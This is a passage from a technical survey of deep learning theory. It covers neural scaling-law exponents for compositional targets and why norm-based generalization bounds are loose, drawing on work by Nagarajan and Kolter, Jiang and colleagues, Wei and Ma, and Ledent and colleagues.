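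*Neural Scaling Laws of Deep ReLU and Deep Operator Network* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives scaling laws for networks whose inputs are functions, such as the initial state of a physical system. Without further structure, its bound on the squared error falls only as a power of ln n/ln ln n. If the input functions have a one-dimensional domain, increasing the data a hundredfold from 50,000 examples lowers this bound by about 35%. If every input is a combination of three fixed functions and the outputs also have a one-dimensional domain, the bound falls as n^(−1/3), and the same increase in data reduces it by a factor of 4.6.

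### When architecture changes the exponent

The minimax rate applies to every method, so no architecture can have a better exponent for all β-smooth targets on a manifold. Some published bounds for convolutional networks fall more slowly with n than those for fully connected ones. For example, the 2023 paper on optimal approximation rates gives n^(−1/6) for β = 1 and D = 5, compared with n^(−2/7) for two-layer networks. But Liu and colleagues report that other proofs give convolutional networks the same rate as fully connected ones, so the difference comes from the method of proof.

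Architecture can change the exponent when the target has a structure that most smooth functions lack. Suppose the target has eight inputs and combines them in pairs, like a knockout tournament, so that it consists of seven smooth functions of two variables each. A network with the same structure can approximate each part separately. An error of t in one part takes about t^(−2/β) weights, and the full target takes seven times as many. A method that treats the target as a general function of eight variables needs about t^(−8/β). Balancing approximation and noise as before gives

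n^(−2β/(2β+2)) instead of n^(−2β/(2β+8)).

With β = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data at the first rate and 8 times as much at the second, general rate. For a tree with 1,024 inputs, the first rate's exponent stays the same, but halving the error at the general rate takes 2²⁵⁷ times as much data.

The constant still depends on the depth of the tree, because errors in the lower parts can grow on the way up, as in the covering proof of the spectral bound. If every function in the larger tree has Lipschitz constant 1.5, an error at the bottom can be about 38 times larger at the output. This factor is again a product of Lipschitz constants, but here they are the constants of the functions that make up the target.

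Schmidt-Hieber's 2017 theorem covers compositions of this kind in general and shows that sparse deep networks reach the minimax rate for them, up to logarithmic factors. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) describes this as a natural advantage of deep networks over classical approximation methods. The 2023 sparse-network bound of Galanti and colleagues bounds the complexity of such trees, but obtaining the exponent for the total error also requires an approximation argument like this one.

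Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022), in *Precision Machine Learning*, found signs of the same effect in trained networks. They used formulas from physics as targets and drew the inputs at random from a full D-dimensional box, so the data had no low-dimensional structure. The squared error of linear interpolation between data points fell as N^(−4/D). On problems with many variables, the error of ReLU networks often fell faster, as N^(−4/2), at least at small sizes. The 2 is the largest number of variables that any single step of the formula combines. For example, x₁ · x₂ · x₃ has three inputs but needs only two multiplications of two numbers each. Networks with one module per step scaled similarly to ordinary ones and were slightly more accurate, which suggests that the ordinary networks had found much of the structure on their own.

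Sharma and Kaplan had already seen a special case when they added the outputs of a teacher with three inputs and a teacher with six. The measured dimension of the combined data was about the sum of the two dimensions, but the exponent matched the larger dimension alone. A dimension measured from the data can therefore overestimate the difficulty of a task that splits into parts.

Convolutional networks suit local targets. Suppose the target is a sum of smooth functions, each of which depends on one 3×3 patch of a 1,024-pixel greyscale image. Each function has nine variables, so for β = 2 the balance gives an exponent of 4/13 instead of 4/1,028. If the function is the same for every patch, a network with shared weights has to learn one function instead of about a thousand. This can reduce the data needed by a large constant factor, but it doesn't change the exponent, which comes from the local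 connections.

### Kernels, ideal minimizers and trained networks

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyses how convolutional networks learn local targets in the limit of infinite width, where training becomes kernel regression, which predicts from fixed measures of similarity between inputs. Favero finds that these networks overcome the curse of dimensionality by adapting to the spatial scale of the target. The theory is more realistic in one respect, because a computer can find the kernel regression solution directly. But a kernel's features stay fixed during training, so the result does not cover finite networks that learn their features. Favero also studies data from simple grammars, which build large patterns out of smaller ones, and shows that the number of examples needed to learn them grows only polynomially with the data dimension.

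The other results differ in what they assume about training.

| Result | How the method finds the network |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Nakada and Imaizumi | exact minimum of the training loss, with a limited number of non-zero weights |
| Jiao and colleagues | any network within the norm budget, with the optimization error added to the bound |
| Yang and Zhou, two-layer networks | exact minimum under a norm limit or penalty |
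| Favero, local targets | kernel regression |
| Sharma and Kaplan, Michaud and colleagues | ordinary training, with measured exponents and no proof |

For sparse networks, it is a serious assumption that the method finds the exact minimum. If nobody knows which connections the target needs, the method has to search over all ways to place the non-zero weights. This search adds only a logarithmic factor to the complexity, but there are far too many placements to try. Gradient descent does not enforce a limit on the number of non-zero weights. Jiao and colleagues hope that results on gradient descent in very wide networks will handle the optimization error, but those results would also have to keep the norm within its limit. Their theorem for training with a norm penalty covers only labels without noise.

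Optimization error can dominate even in one dimension. Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU networks did worse on a one-variable problem than the interpolation method with the same number of parameters. A ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable exactly, so they attribute the whole shortfall to training.

Even minimizing a norm exactly may not find the structure of a target. *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2023) studies two-layer networks that fit all the training labels with the smallest possible norm. The target is parity, the product of D inputs that are each +1 or −1. Parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a network that depends on a single direction of the input can compute it. But fitting all 2^D points this way takes a norm of order D^(3/2), while a network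 that averages over many directions needs only order D.

The smallest-norm solution therefore does not use the one-dimensional structure, and it needs more examples than some other methods. With far fewer than about D² random examples, there is a probability of at least 1/2 that every smallest-norm fit does hardly better on new inputs than always predicting zero. Other methods can learn parity from a number of examples proportional to D. For D = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000.

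## Experiments and theorems that show the bounds are loose

For realistic networks, norm-based bounds are usually vacuous, often by many orders of magnitude. Part of the excess comes from the product of norms, which describes a worst case that a trained network need not come near. From 2019 on, researchers also found problems that better constants cannot fix. Some bounds increase with the size of the training set, and on some learning problems the standard form of uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound.

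### Layers that stretch different directions

The product of spectral norms can far exceed the true Lipschitz constant when layers stretch different directions, as the earlier example of two alternating matrices showed. In wide layers, this mismatch can arise by chance. Suppose two layers of width 1,024 each stretch one direction tenfold and send every perpendicular direction to zero. The combined map has norm 100 · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the first layer's output and the direction that the second layer stretches. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/32 in absolute value, so the combined norm is about 3. For five such layers, the product of norms is 100,000, while the norm of the combined map is about 0.1.

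The effect is milder when each layer passes on many directions. For ten large square matrices with independent random entries, each scaled to have spectral norm 2, the product of the norms is 1,024, but the norm of the combined map is about 5.3 by random matrix theory. A typical input keeps roughly its original length through all ten layers.

Training makes the layers' weights depend on one another, so random matrices are only a rough guide to trained networks. Li and colleagues (2018) also found a gap in a simplified VGG19, where the Jacobian norm was about 100 times smaller than the product of spectral norms. However, some of that gap comes from neurons whose ReLU outputs zero, so it doesn't isolate the effect of misaligned layers.

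### Rescaling a single neuron

The product of norms can also change while the function stays the same. Multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU neuron by 100 makes its output 100 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 cancels this. Rescaling a whole layer in this way leaves the product of norms unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron usually changes it.

For example, the network f(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) has two hidden neurons. Its first matrix is the identity and its second is the row (1, 1). If we rescale the first neuron by 100, the first matrix has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), and the second matrix becomes (0.01, 1).

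| Measure | Original weights | After rescaling one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 1.41 | 100 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 2 | 100 |
| Path norm | 2 | 2 |

The network makes the same predictions with the same margins, so the larger products only loosen the bound.

The same freedom to rescale weights affects PAC-Bayes bounds. With a Gaussian prior, their KL term contains the squared weights, so inflating one neuron's incoming weights can make the term arbitrarily large. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, searched for the rescaling with the smallest KL term. They tested fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The KL term typically fell by a factor of about four, and the bound, which depends roughly on the square root of that term, fell by about half. This brought some vacuous bounds below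 1, but a factor of two is small compared with the excess in the product bounds.

### The path norm

The path norm, in the last row of the table, does not change under neuron rescaling. It is the sum, over all paths from an input coordinate to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. In the example, rescaling changes the weights on one of the two paths from 1 · 1 to 100 · 0.01 and leaves the other at 1 · 1, so the sum stays at 2. In general, every path through a neuron uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the rescaling factors cancel.

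The path norm also gives a valid bound. In a network with one output, we can rescale each hidden neuron, working from the bottom layer up, so that the absolute values of its incoming weights add up to 1. The factor removed from each neuron moves into its outgoing weights, so the absolute values of the weights entering the output finally add up to the path norm. The bound of Golowich and colleagues for sums of absolute weights applies to this rescaled network, with the path norm in place of the product A^L. No other rescaling gives a smaller product of the layers' largest sums.

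The path norm ignores the signs of the weights, so it does not account for cancellation between paths. For five orthogonal layers of width 1,024 whose entries all have absolute value 1/32, the path norm of a single output is 32⁵, or about 34 million, although the network without activations preserves the length of every input. A common variant that squares the weights before multiplying them gives 1 in this example, but for deep networks, the guarantee still depends on width when the squared weights at each neuron are limited.

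Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how stable the path norm is. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale photographs of clothing, with sample sizes from 100 to 50,000. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the sample grew. With the Adam optimizer and the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. When Adam's learning rate was reduced to 0.001, the path norm started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three settings.

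A tenfold change in Adam's learning rate also reversed how the path norm responded to randomly corrupted labels. Zhang and Louis acknowledge the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because different optimizers can find different functions. But this hardly justifies a measure changing by several orders of magnitude when the test error barely changes.

Normalization layers allow another kind of rescaling, which the path norm does not cancel. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules for networks with these layers can produce the same function at every step, even though the weights grow without limit under one of the schedules. That schedule raises the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to compensate.

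### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound can be too large by a constant factor and still predict how the error changes with more data. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) include predicting this change among seven properties they want from a theory of generalization. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) test whether the two spectral bounds from 2017 do so.

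The experiments used fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, trained on MNIST samples of increasing size n. Training used SGD with one example per step and the cross-entropy loss, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Fixing γ at 10 therefore keeps the training term in the bounds at most 0.01 for every n.

The test error fell as n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The bounds increased as n^0.68 because this growth outweighed their division by √n. At these rates, ten times as much data multiplies the test error by 0.37 and the bounds by 4.8.

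Could a larger margin or a different architecture remove the problem? Nagarajan and Kolter varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | Growth of the bounds | Growth of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| γ set to the median margin | n^0.48 | n^(−0.43) |
| Width 128 | n^0.94 | not given |
| Width 2,000 | n^0.79 | not given |
| One hidden layer, 50,000 neurons | n^(−0.066) at best | n^(−0.35) |
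| 32 examples per step | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |

The growth thus depends on the training method and the architecture. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fall as the sample size n grows, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. At n = 16,384, smaller batches gave a slightly lower test error but made the bounds about 100 times larger. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the bounds increase because noisier updates move the weights further from their initial values.

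A better reference matrix would not help much. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent samples, and the distance between the two solutions also grew with n. It grew even when both networks saw the same examples in different orders. If the solutions are far from each other, no single reference matrix can be close to all of them. Yet the networks on the straight line between two solutions had the same test error as the solutions, so much of this distance had no visible effect on accuracy.

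Bounds that use Frobenius norms have a similar problem once n is large compared with the width. In networks of width 256, the Euclidean norm of all the weights grew as n^0.42 for sample sizes above 8,192.

### A linear problem where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then showed that choosing the class more carefully does not always fix such bounds. They constructed a classification problem, with a linear classifier, where uniform convergence fails even when it is applied only to the classifiers that training can return.

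A few coordinates of each input encode the label y (+1 or −1) as the vector 2y · u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise with variance 32/D each, so the noise has a squared length of about 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero weights, so the weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal contributes 4 to the margin on a new input. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1, because the new noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise stored in the weights. The classifier therefore misclassifies only about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, so the margin is about 36 and the training error is zero.

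If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label, the noise contributes −32 instead of +32, and the margin becomes about −28. The classifier then gets every example in the reversed sample wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original.

Uniform convergence therefore cannot give a useful bound here. A uniform convergence bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for all classifiers at once. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples the bound holds on both the sample and its reversed version. For nearly all of these samples, the trained classifier has an error close to 0 on new data and an error of 1 on the reversed sample. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it must be close to 1.

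The theorem makes this precise for any ε > 0. If D exceeds n by a sufficiently large logarithmic factor, and the ramp loss has a threshold γ between 0 and 1, then

- the generalization gap is at most ε,
- every two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε, even over only those classifiers that training returns on the remaining samples.

A standard norm-based bound fails in the same way at a larger threshold. The weight vector has length 6√n, which grows with n as it did in the MNIST experiments, and the inputs have length about 5.7. With γ = 36, the complexity term is about 2 · 6 · 5.7/36, or 1.9, for every n. At this threshold even a perfect bound would be about 0.89, because that is the ramp loss on new data, where the typical margin is only 4. The ramp loss on the training sample is near 0.

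### What Nagarajan and Kolter proved

The theorem is an existence result about a particular training procedure on particular data distributions. The distribution changes with n, because the signal weakens and the noise must have more than n coordinates. If D stayed fixed while n grew, parameter counting would eventually give a small bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter also give two examples with neural networks. One is an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights, whose trained solution they can write down. The other is a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons that classifies points by which of two spheres they lie on, where the spheres have radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained this network with SGD on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). To build the bad sample, they moved each training point to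 the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although the new sample has the same distribution as the old one. This misclassification is an experimental finding, and the failure of uniform convergence follows from it by the earlier argument.

They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations around the training data. The theorem does not prove this, and it does not rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

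Later summaries sometimes overstate Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) write that the two proved every uniform bound over a fixed set to be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorize noise. The theorem does not cover all of deep learning, and its proof does not rely on memorization. In the linear example, uniform convergence fails even when every classifier in the class has a test error below ε. The memorization argument is closer to the 2016 random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues.

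*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification, where learnability means that a class can be learned under every distribution. This is compatible with the fact that uniform convergence can fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

### Do one-sided bounds escape?

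A generalization guarantee only has to rule out networks that do much worse on new data than on the sample. In the linear example, the classifier instead does much worse on the reversed sample than on new data. A one-sided bound could ignore this difference, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to such a bound.

The reply is correct, but the usual tools do not produce one-sided bounds. A Rademacher complexity bound limits both directions at once, because replacing every function g by −g leaves the average match with random signs unchanged. The theorem therefore applies to the norm-based bounds derived from Rademacher complexity. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in this setting, although they look one-sided in their usual form. They know of no easy way to make any of these tools purely one-sided.

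A small one-sided bound exists in the linear example because every classifier in the reduced class has a test error of at most ε, so its test error can exceed its training error by at most ε. But this argument assumes the low test error that a generalization bound is supposed to prove. A useful reply would derive a one-sided bound from the training data, the weights and the training procedure.

### Ranking ten thousand networks

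A loose bound could still be useful if it correctly ranked networks by how well they generalize. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures do this. They varied seven choices, including depth, width, learning rate, dropout and weight decay, with three options each, which gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They aimed to stop training at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not reveal the ranking.

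The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation τ. For each pair of networks, the measure ranks the two generalization gaps either correctly or in the wrong order. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so it runs from −1 to 1. An overall τ can mislead if one choice, such as depth, dominates the ranking, so Jiang and colleagues also computed τ among networks that differ in only one choice and averaged the result over all seven choices.

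| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Depth only | Learning rate only | Weight decay only | All networks | Average over the seven choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.909 | −0.722 | −0.142 | −0.559 | −0.482 |
| Spectral bound, zero reference | −0.908 | −0.665 | −0.073 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.909 | 0.538 | 0.731 | −0.297 | 0.117 |
| Balanced sum of Frobenius norms | 0.913 | 0.538 | 0.731 | 0.418 | 0.378 |
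| Path norm | 0.925 | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.370 | 0.280 |

The product of spectral norms ranked about 78% of all pairs incorrectly. Deeper networks in this collection generalized better but usually had a larger product. The product and the number of weights both had a correlation of −0.909 for depth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may not be enough to capture a network's capacity. Misaligned layers would be one reason, but the experiment did not measure alignment.

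The spectral product also had a negative correlation for each of the other six choices, so depth alone does not explain the result. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, usually reduced the generalization gap but increased the norms.

For Frobenius norms, the main problem is how the bound combines the layers. The balanced sum is the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling whole layers can achieve, and it equals L · P^(2/L), where P is the product of the Frobenius norms. At a fixed depth it ranks networks the same way as P, so their rows in the table agree for learning rate and weight decay. But the balanced sum does not grow exponentially with depth, and its correlation for depth is 0.913, compared with −0.909 for P.

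The results also go against the idea that measuring weights from their initial values should help. The distance from initialization had an overall correlation of −0.263, while the norm of the weights had one of 0.073. Measuring from zero instead of the initial weights also improved the spectral bound's correlation slightly, from −0.576 to −0.537.

The path norm did much better than the spectral measures, ranking about 69% of pairs correctly. On the second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), its overall correlation was 0.56, compared with −0.56 for the spectral product. In the main CIFAR-10 results, the path norm correlated positively for every choice, but in the full results its correlation for dropout was −0.190.

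These rankings don't contradict the theorems, since a valid upper bound can rank networks in the wrong order. But they weaken the argument that a vacuous bound still identifies what makes networks generalize. However, Jiang and colleagues tested only fairly small convolutional networks for image classification, and Valle-Pérez and Louis note that these tests did not systematically vary the amount or difficulty of the data.

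### Worst cases instead of averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory is incomplete if it predicts the effect of depth correctly in most settings but always wrongly in one, and that an average score can hide this failure. The paper therefore looks at the worst result for each measure.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of settings that differ in one choice: learning rate, width, depth, dataset or training-set size. They ran each setting with ten different random seeds, which gave 100 comparisons per pair. They discarded comparisons where the difference in generalization was too small to separate from random variation. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained, because width hardly affected generalization in these networks.

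The study covered 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure predicted the wrong direction in all the comparisons for at least one pair of settings. No measure was reliable for changes in depth or width. The norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did. On average, the path norm again did well and the spectral measures did badly.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, so the growth with n that Nagarajan and Kolter found is not a general property of norm-based bounds. But some bounds based on Frobenius norms did grow with n, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, such as those with depth 2 and width 8.

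A measure fails the worst-case standard if it fails on a single pair of settings. Dziugaite and colleagues use this standard to find where a theory stops working, and they do not expect any useful theory to hold under every change. For instance, multiplying a linear classifier's weights by 10 after training changes its norm but not its errors. A norm-based bound may still describe classifiers that come directly from training.

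### Does cross-entropy training inflate the norms?

One defence of norm-based bounds attributes the growth of the norms with n to the loss function. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by enlarging the weights after the network has fitted every label. With two classes, an example with a margin of 10 has a loss of about 0.00005, and doubling all scores reduces it to about 0.000000002. On this view, the norms depend mostly on how long training continued, so their growth with n need not reflect greater complexity.

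Enlarging the weights cannot by itself explain why the bounds grow. In a network without biases, multiplying all weights by a common factor scales the product of spectral norms and every margin by the same amount, so their ratio stays fixed. In Nagarajan and Kolter's main experiment, however, the product grew roughly as n while the median margin grew only as n^0.2.

Nagarajan and Kolter also repeated the experiment with the squared loss, which has its minimum at finite weights. The distance from initialization still grew, as n^0.35, but the product of spectral norms grew only as n^0.315 for samples of at least 2,048. Ten times as much data doubled the product, compared with a tenfold increase under cross-entropy. The loss seems to account for much of the growth in the product but little of the growth in the distance. If the margins stayed constant, the two growth rates would still roughly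 cancel the factor 1/√n, so the bound would not fall with more data. The CIFAR-5m experiment, where the product of filter norms levelled off, also used the squared loss, but it controlled the norms directly too.

How the norms change after fitting also depends on the optimizer. In Zhang and Louis's FashionMNIST experiments, a network trained by SGD with momentum fitted all the training labels after about 27 epochs (passes through the data), and its path norm then declined slowly. With Adam at the same learning rate, fitting took about 114 epochs, and the path norm kept rising afterwards. Both runs used cross-entropy, so this loss does not always inflate the norms. Zhang and Louis consider it plausible that Adam amplifies the growth of the scores and SGD with momentum restrains it.

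One could test this defence directly by training the same architecture at many sample sizes, with both losses and several batch sizes, and recording the norms and margins when the network first fits all its training labels and again much later. If the defence is right, the bounds should fall with n at the first checkpoint and grow only afterwards, and the squared loss should largely remove the later growth. If the bounds already grow with n at the first checkpoint under both losses, the cause must lie in how the network fits the data.

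## Replacing worst-case norms with measured activations, rank and sparsity

The product of spectral norms, S, describes a network in which every layer stretches its input as much as it can. After training, one can measure the actual lengths of the vectors inside the network on the training examples, and how many directions or weights each layer uses. Since 2019, several papers have proved bounds that use such measurements. These bounds depend less on S, in the extreme case only logarithmically, but most of them depend more strongly on the width or the number of weights.

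### Penalizing large activations in the loss

*Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) starts from the covering proof of Bartlett and colleagues. In that proof, the difficulty of covering layer i depends on the length of the vectors entering it and how much the later layers can amplify an error. The proof bounds the length by B · s₁ ⋯ s_(i−1) and the amplification by s_(i+1) ⋯ s_L. Both bounds can grow exponentially with depth, but the true values on the training examples are often far smaller.

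Measured values cannot simply replace worst-case norms. The analyst has to fix the class of networks before seeing the data, but the class "all networks with small activations on this sample" depends on the sample. Small activations on the training images also do not guarantee small activations on new ones.

Loss augmentation solves this by building the measurement into the loss. For a quantity q, such as the length of a hidden layer's output, and a limit κ, the soft indicator equals

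- 1 if q is at most κ,
- 2 − q/κ if q lies between κ and 2κ,
- 0 if q is larger than 2κ.

The augmented loss is then

1 + (loss − 1) · (product of all soft indicators).

Suppose a network has a ramp loss of 0.1 on an image, and the limit on the length of one hidden layer's output is 10. If the output has length 8, the augmented loss is also 0.1. At length 15, the indicator is 0.5 and the augmented loss is 0.55. At length 20 or more, the augmented loss is 1.

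The augmented loss is never below the ordinary one. If each limit is the largest value measured on the sample, all the indicators are 1 there and the two losses agree. Therefore

error on new data ≤ average ramp loss on the sample + complexity term for the augmented losses.

As with the norms, a grid of possible limits lets the analyst choose them after training. If an input's activations at a hidden layer exceed twice that layer's limit, the loss is 1 whatever the later layers do, so the cover has to be accurate only where the activations are moderate. The complexity can therefore be much smaller than before.

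To replace the worst-case bound on amplification by later layers as well, Wei and Ma add an indicator for the spectral norm of the Jacobian across every range of consecutive layers. A ten-layer network needs 55 of these, plus ten for the activations. The indicators also depend on the hidden layers, so they must not change abruptly. But the Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the theorem requires smooth activation functions. Wei and Ma only sketch a version for ReLU networks, and it gets worse as the neurons' inputs approach zero, where the switching happens. They say that Nagarajan and Kolter's PAC-Bayes bound from the same year has the same weakness, and that this weakness matters in practice.

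In its simplified form, the theorem covers networks that classify every training example correctly with margin γ. Let t be the greatest length of any training input or hidden output, and J the largest of the Jacobian norms on the training data, both at least 1. Without logarithms, the main term is

(J/γ + L³J²) · t · (1 + Σ b_i^(2/3))^(3/2) / √n,

where b_i is the sum of the row lengths of W_i. A second term contains the sums of the absolute entries. Neither term contains a product over the layers or an explicit width.

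The drawback of the simplified theorem is its high power of the depth. For ten layers with J = 10 and γ = 1, its first factor is about 100,000, where the spectral bound has S. The theorem therefore improves on the spectral bound only if S is above roughly 100,000. If all ten layers have the same spectral norm, that norm must be above about 3.2. Wei and Ma attribute the unusual powers of J mostly to the simplification, since their full theorem uses each Jacobian norm separately.

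Wei and Ma also measured part of the full bound for a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they multiplied the size of each of three blocks' outputs by the norm of the Jacobian from that block to the final output, then divided the sum by the margin. The largest values were far higher without batch normalization than with it. This could help explain why batch normalization improves generalization. Bounds based only on weights and margins do not address that improvement. They also report that penalizing the Jacobians during training improved test performance, as Sokolić and colleagues had found for a similar penalty.

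### What remains of the product

Two later papers, by Ledent and colleagues in 2025 and by Nong and Ledent in 2026, use a simpler version that penalizes only the activations. The length of a vector never changes faster than the vector itself, so this version also works for ReLU networks. Let a_(i−1) be the greatest length of the vectors entering layer i on the sample, or 1 if that is larger. The factor for layer i then changes from

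B · s₁ ⋯ s_(i−1) · s_(i+1) ⋯ s_L to a_(i−1) · s_(i+1) ⋯ s_L.

Measured activations replace the product of the earlier layers' norms, but the product of the later layers' norms remains. In a network of ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, where inputs and hidden outputs have length at most 1, the original factor is 2⁹ = 512 for every layer. With measured activations, it is still 512 for the first layer, but 16 for the sixth and 1 for the last. The largest factor still doubles with every added layer of norm 2.

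For convolutional networks, both papers measure the longest patch instead of the whole output, which makes a_(i−1) smaller.

### Splitting a matrix at a singular value

Ledent and colleagues also reduce the power to which the product enters the bound. They use the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm. For p between 0 and 2, the Schatten quasi-norm is defined by

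‖W‖_p^p = σ₁^p + σ₂^p + … .

The sum of the p-th powers of a matrix's singular values is the squared Frobenius norm when p = 2, and it approaches the rank, the number of non-zero singular values, as p approaches 0. For the singular values 1, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the sum is 2.0001 for p = 2 and 2.11 for p = 0.5, while the rank is 4. A small positive p therefore gives a soft count of the singular values, to which negligible ones add little.

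The proof covers a single layer by cutting its matrix in two. Suppose W is a w-by-w matrix with ‖W‖_p at most M, and choose a threshold τ. Each singular value above τ contributes at least τ^p to the sum, so there are at most (M/τ)^p of them. They form a matrix of low rank, which about 2w numbers per direction describe completely. Parameter counting covers this part with a list whose logarithm is of order

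w · (M/τ)^p.

The remaining matrix has at most w singular values, none above τ, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most wτ². For inputs of length at most B and a permitted error t, the covering theorem that Ledent and colleagues had used for convolutional networks in 2021 gives a logarithm of order

w · τ² · B²/t².

Raising the threshold makes the low-rank part cheaper and the remainder more expensive. The two costs are equal at τ = M^(p/(p+2)) · (t/B)^(2/(p+2)), where the total is of order

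w · (MB/t)^(2p/(p+2)),

apart from logarithms.

For example, let w = 1,000, p = 0.5, B = 1 and t = 0.1, and suppose the square roots of the singular values add up to 20, so that M = 400. At most 27 singular values exceed the best threshold, 0.53. The low-rank part then takes about 54,000 numbers, and the remainder adds about 28,000 to the logarithm, whereas counting every entry of the matrix would give a million.

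### The exponent of the product in a deep network

In a deep network, the earlier layers can lengthen a layer's inputs by a factor of up to the product of their spectral norms, and the later layers reduce the permitted error by a factor of the product of theirs. Both effects increase B/t, the ratio of input length to permitted error, so the product of spectral norms S enters the logarithm of the covering number with exponent 2p/(p+2). The generalization gap depends on the square root of that logarithm, so S enters the gap with exponent p/(p+2).

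If all layers have width w and the same p, and all reference matrices are zero, the main term of the theorem is

√(L/n) · (L · B · S/γ)^(p/(p+2)) · w^((p+1)/(p+2)) · (Σ r_i^(2/(p+2)))^(1/2),

without constants and logarithms. Here r_i is the soft rank of layer i, the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values after division by the largest one. There are also terms of order √(L³/n) and √(ln(1/δ)/n).

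The width factor has two sources. Counting parameters contributes √w, because each direction of the low-rank part takes about 2w numbers to specify. The remaining factor, w^(p/(2(p+2))), arises because the cover limits the error in each coordinate, while the error in the next layer depends on the Euclidean length of the whole error vector, which can be √w times larger. For w = 1,000 and p = 0.5, these factors are about 32 and 2.

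The table shows how the factors change with p for a layer of width 1,000 whose singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1,000. The last two columns give the product of the factors for S, the width and the rank, setting B = γ = 1 and omitting the depth factors.

| p | What S = 10⁶ becomes | Width factor | Rank factor | Total for S = 10⁶ | Total for S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 178 | 1.1 | 201,000 | 201 |
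| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 19,600 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 63 | 5.2 | 5,200 | 328 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 37 | 20 | 1,460 | 757 |
| → 0 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With p = 0.5, a product of a million shrinks to about 16, and as p approaches 0 it remains only inside logarithms. For S = 10⁶, the last row of the table is the best, but it is no better than counting all the weights because this matrix has full rank. For S = 1, values of p between 1 and 2 are best, and the total is about a fifth of the parameter-counting total. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, so the analyst can choose the best p for each layer after training.

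Exact low rank makes the limit p → 0 more useful. If every layer has rank r, the bound requires on the order of L² · w · r examples, compared with L² · w² for parameter counting. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10 therefore needs about 10⁶ examples instead of 10⁸. For the same network, the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound requires about 10⁷ examples if S = 1, and S² times as many in general.

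The initial weights are usually a poor reference matrix here, although they often help in the older bounds. Random initial weights have full rank, so subtracting them from a low-rank matrix removes the low-rank structure that the bound relies on. Ledent and colleagues find that the zero matrix typically works better.
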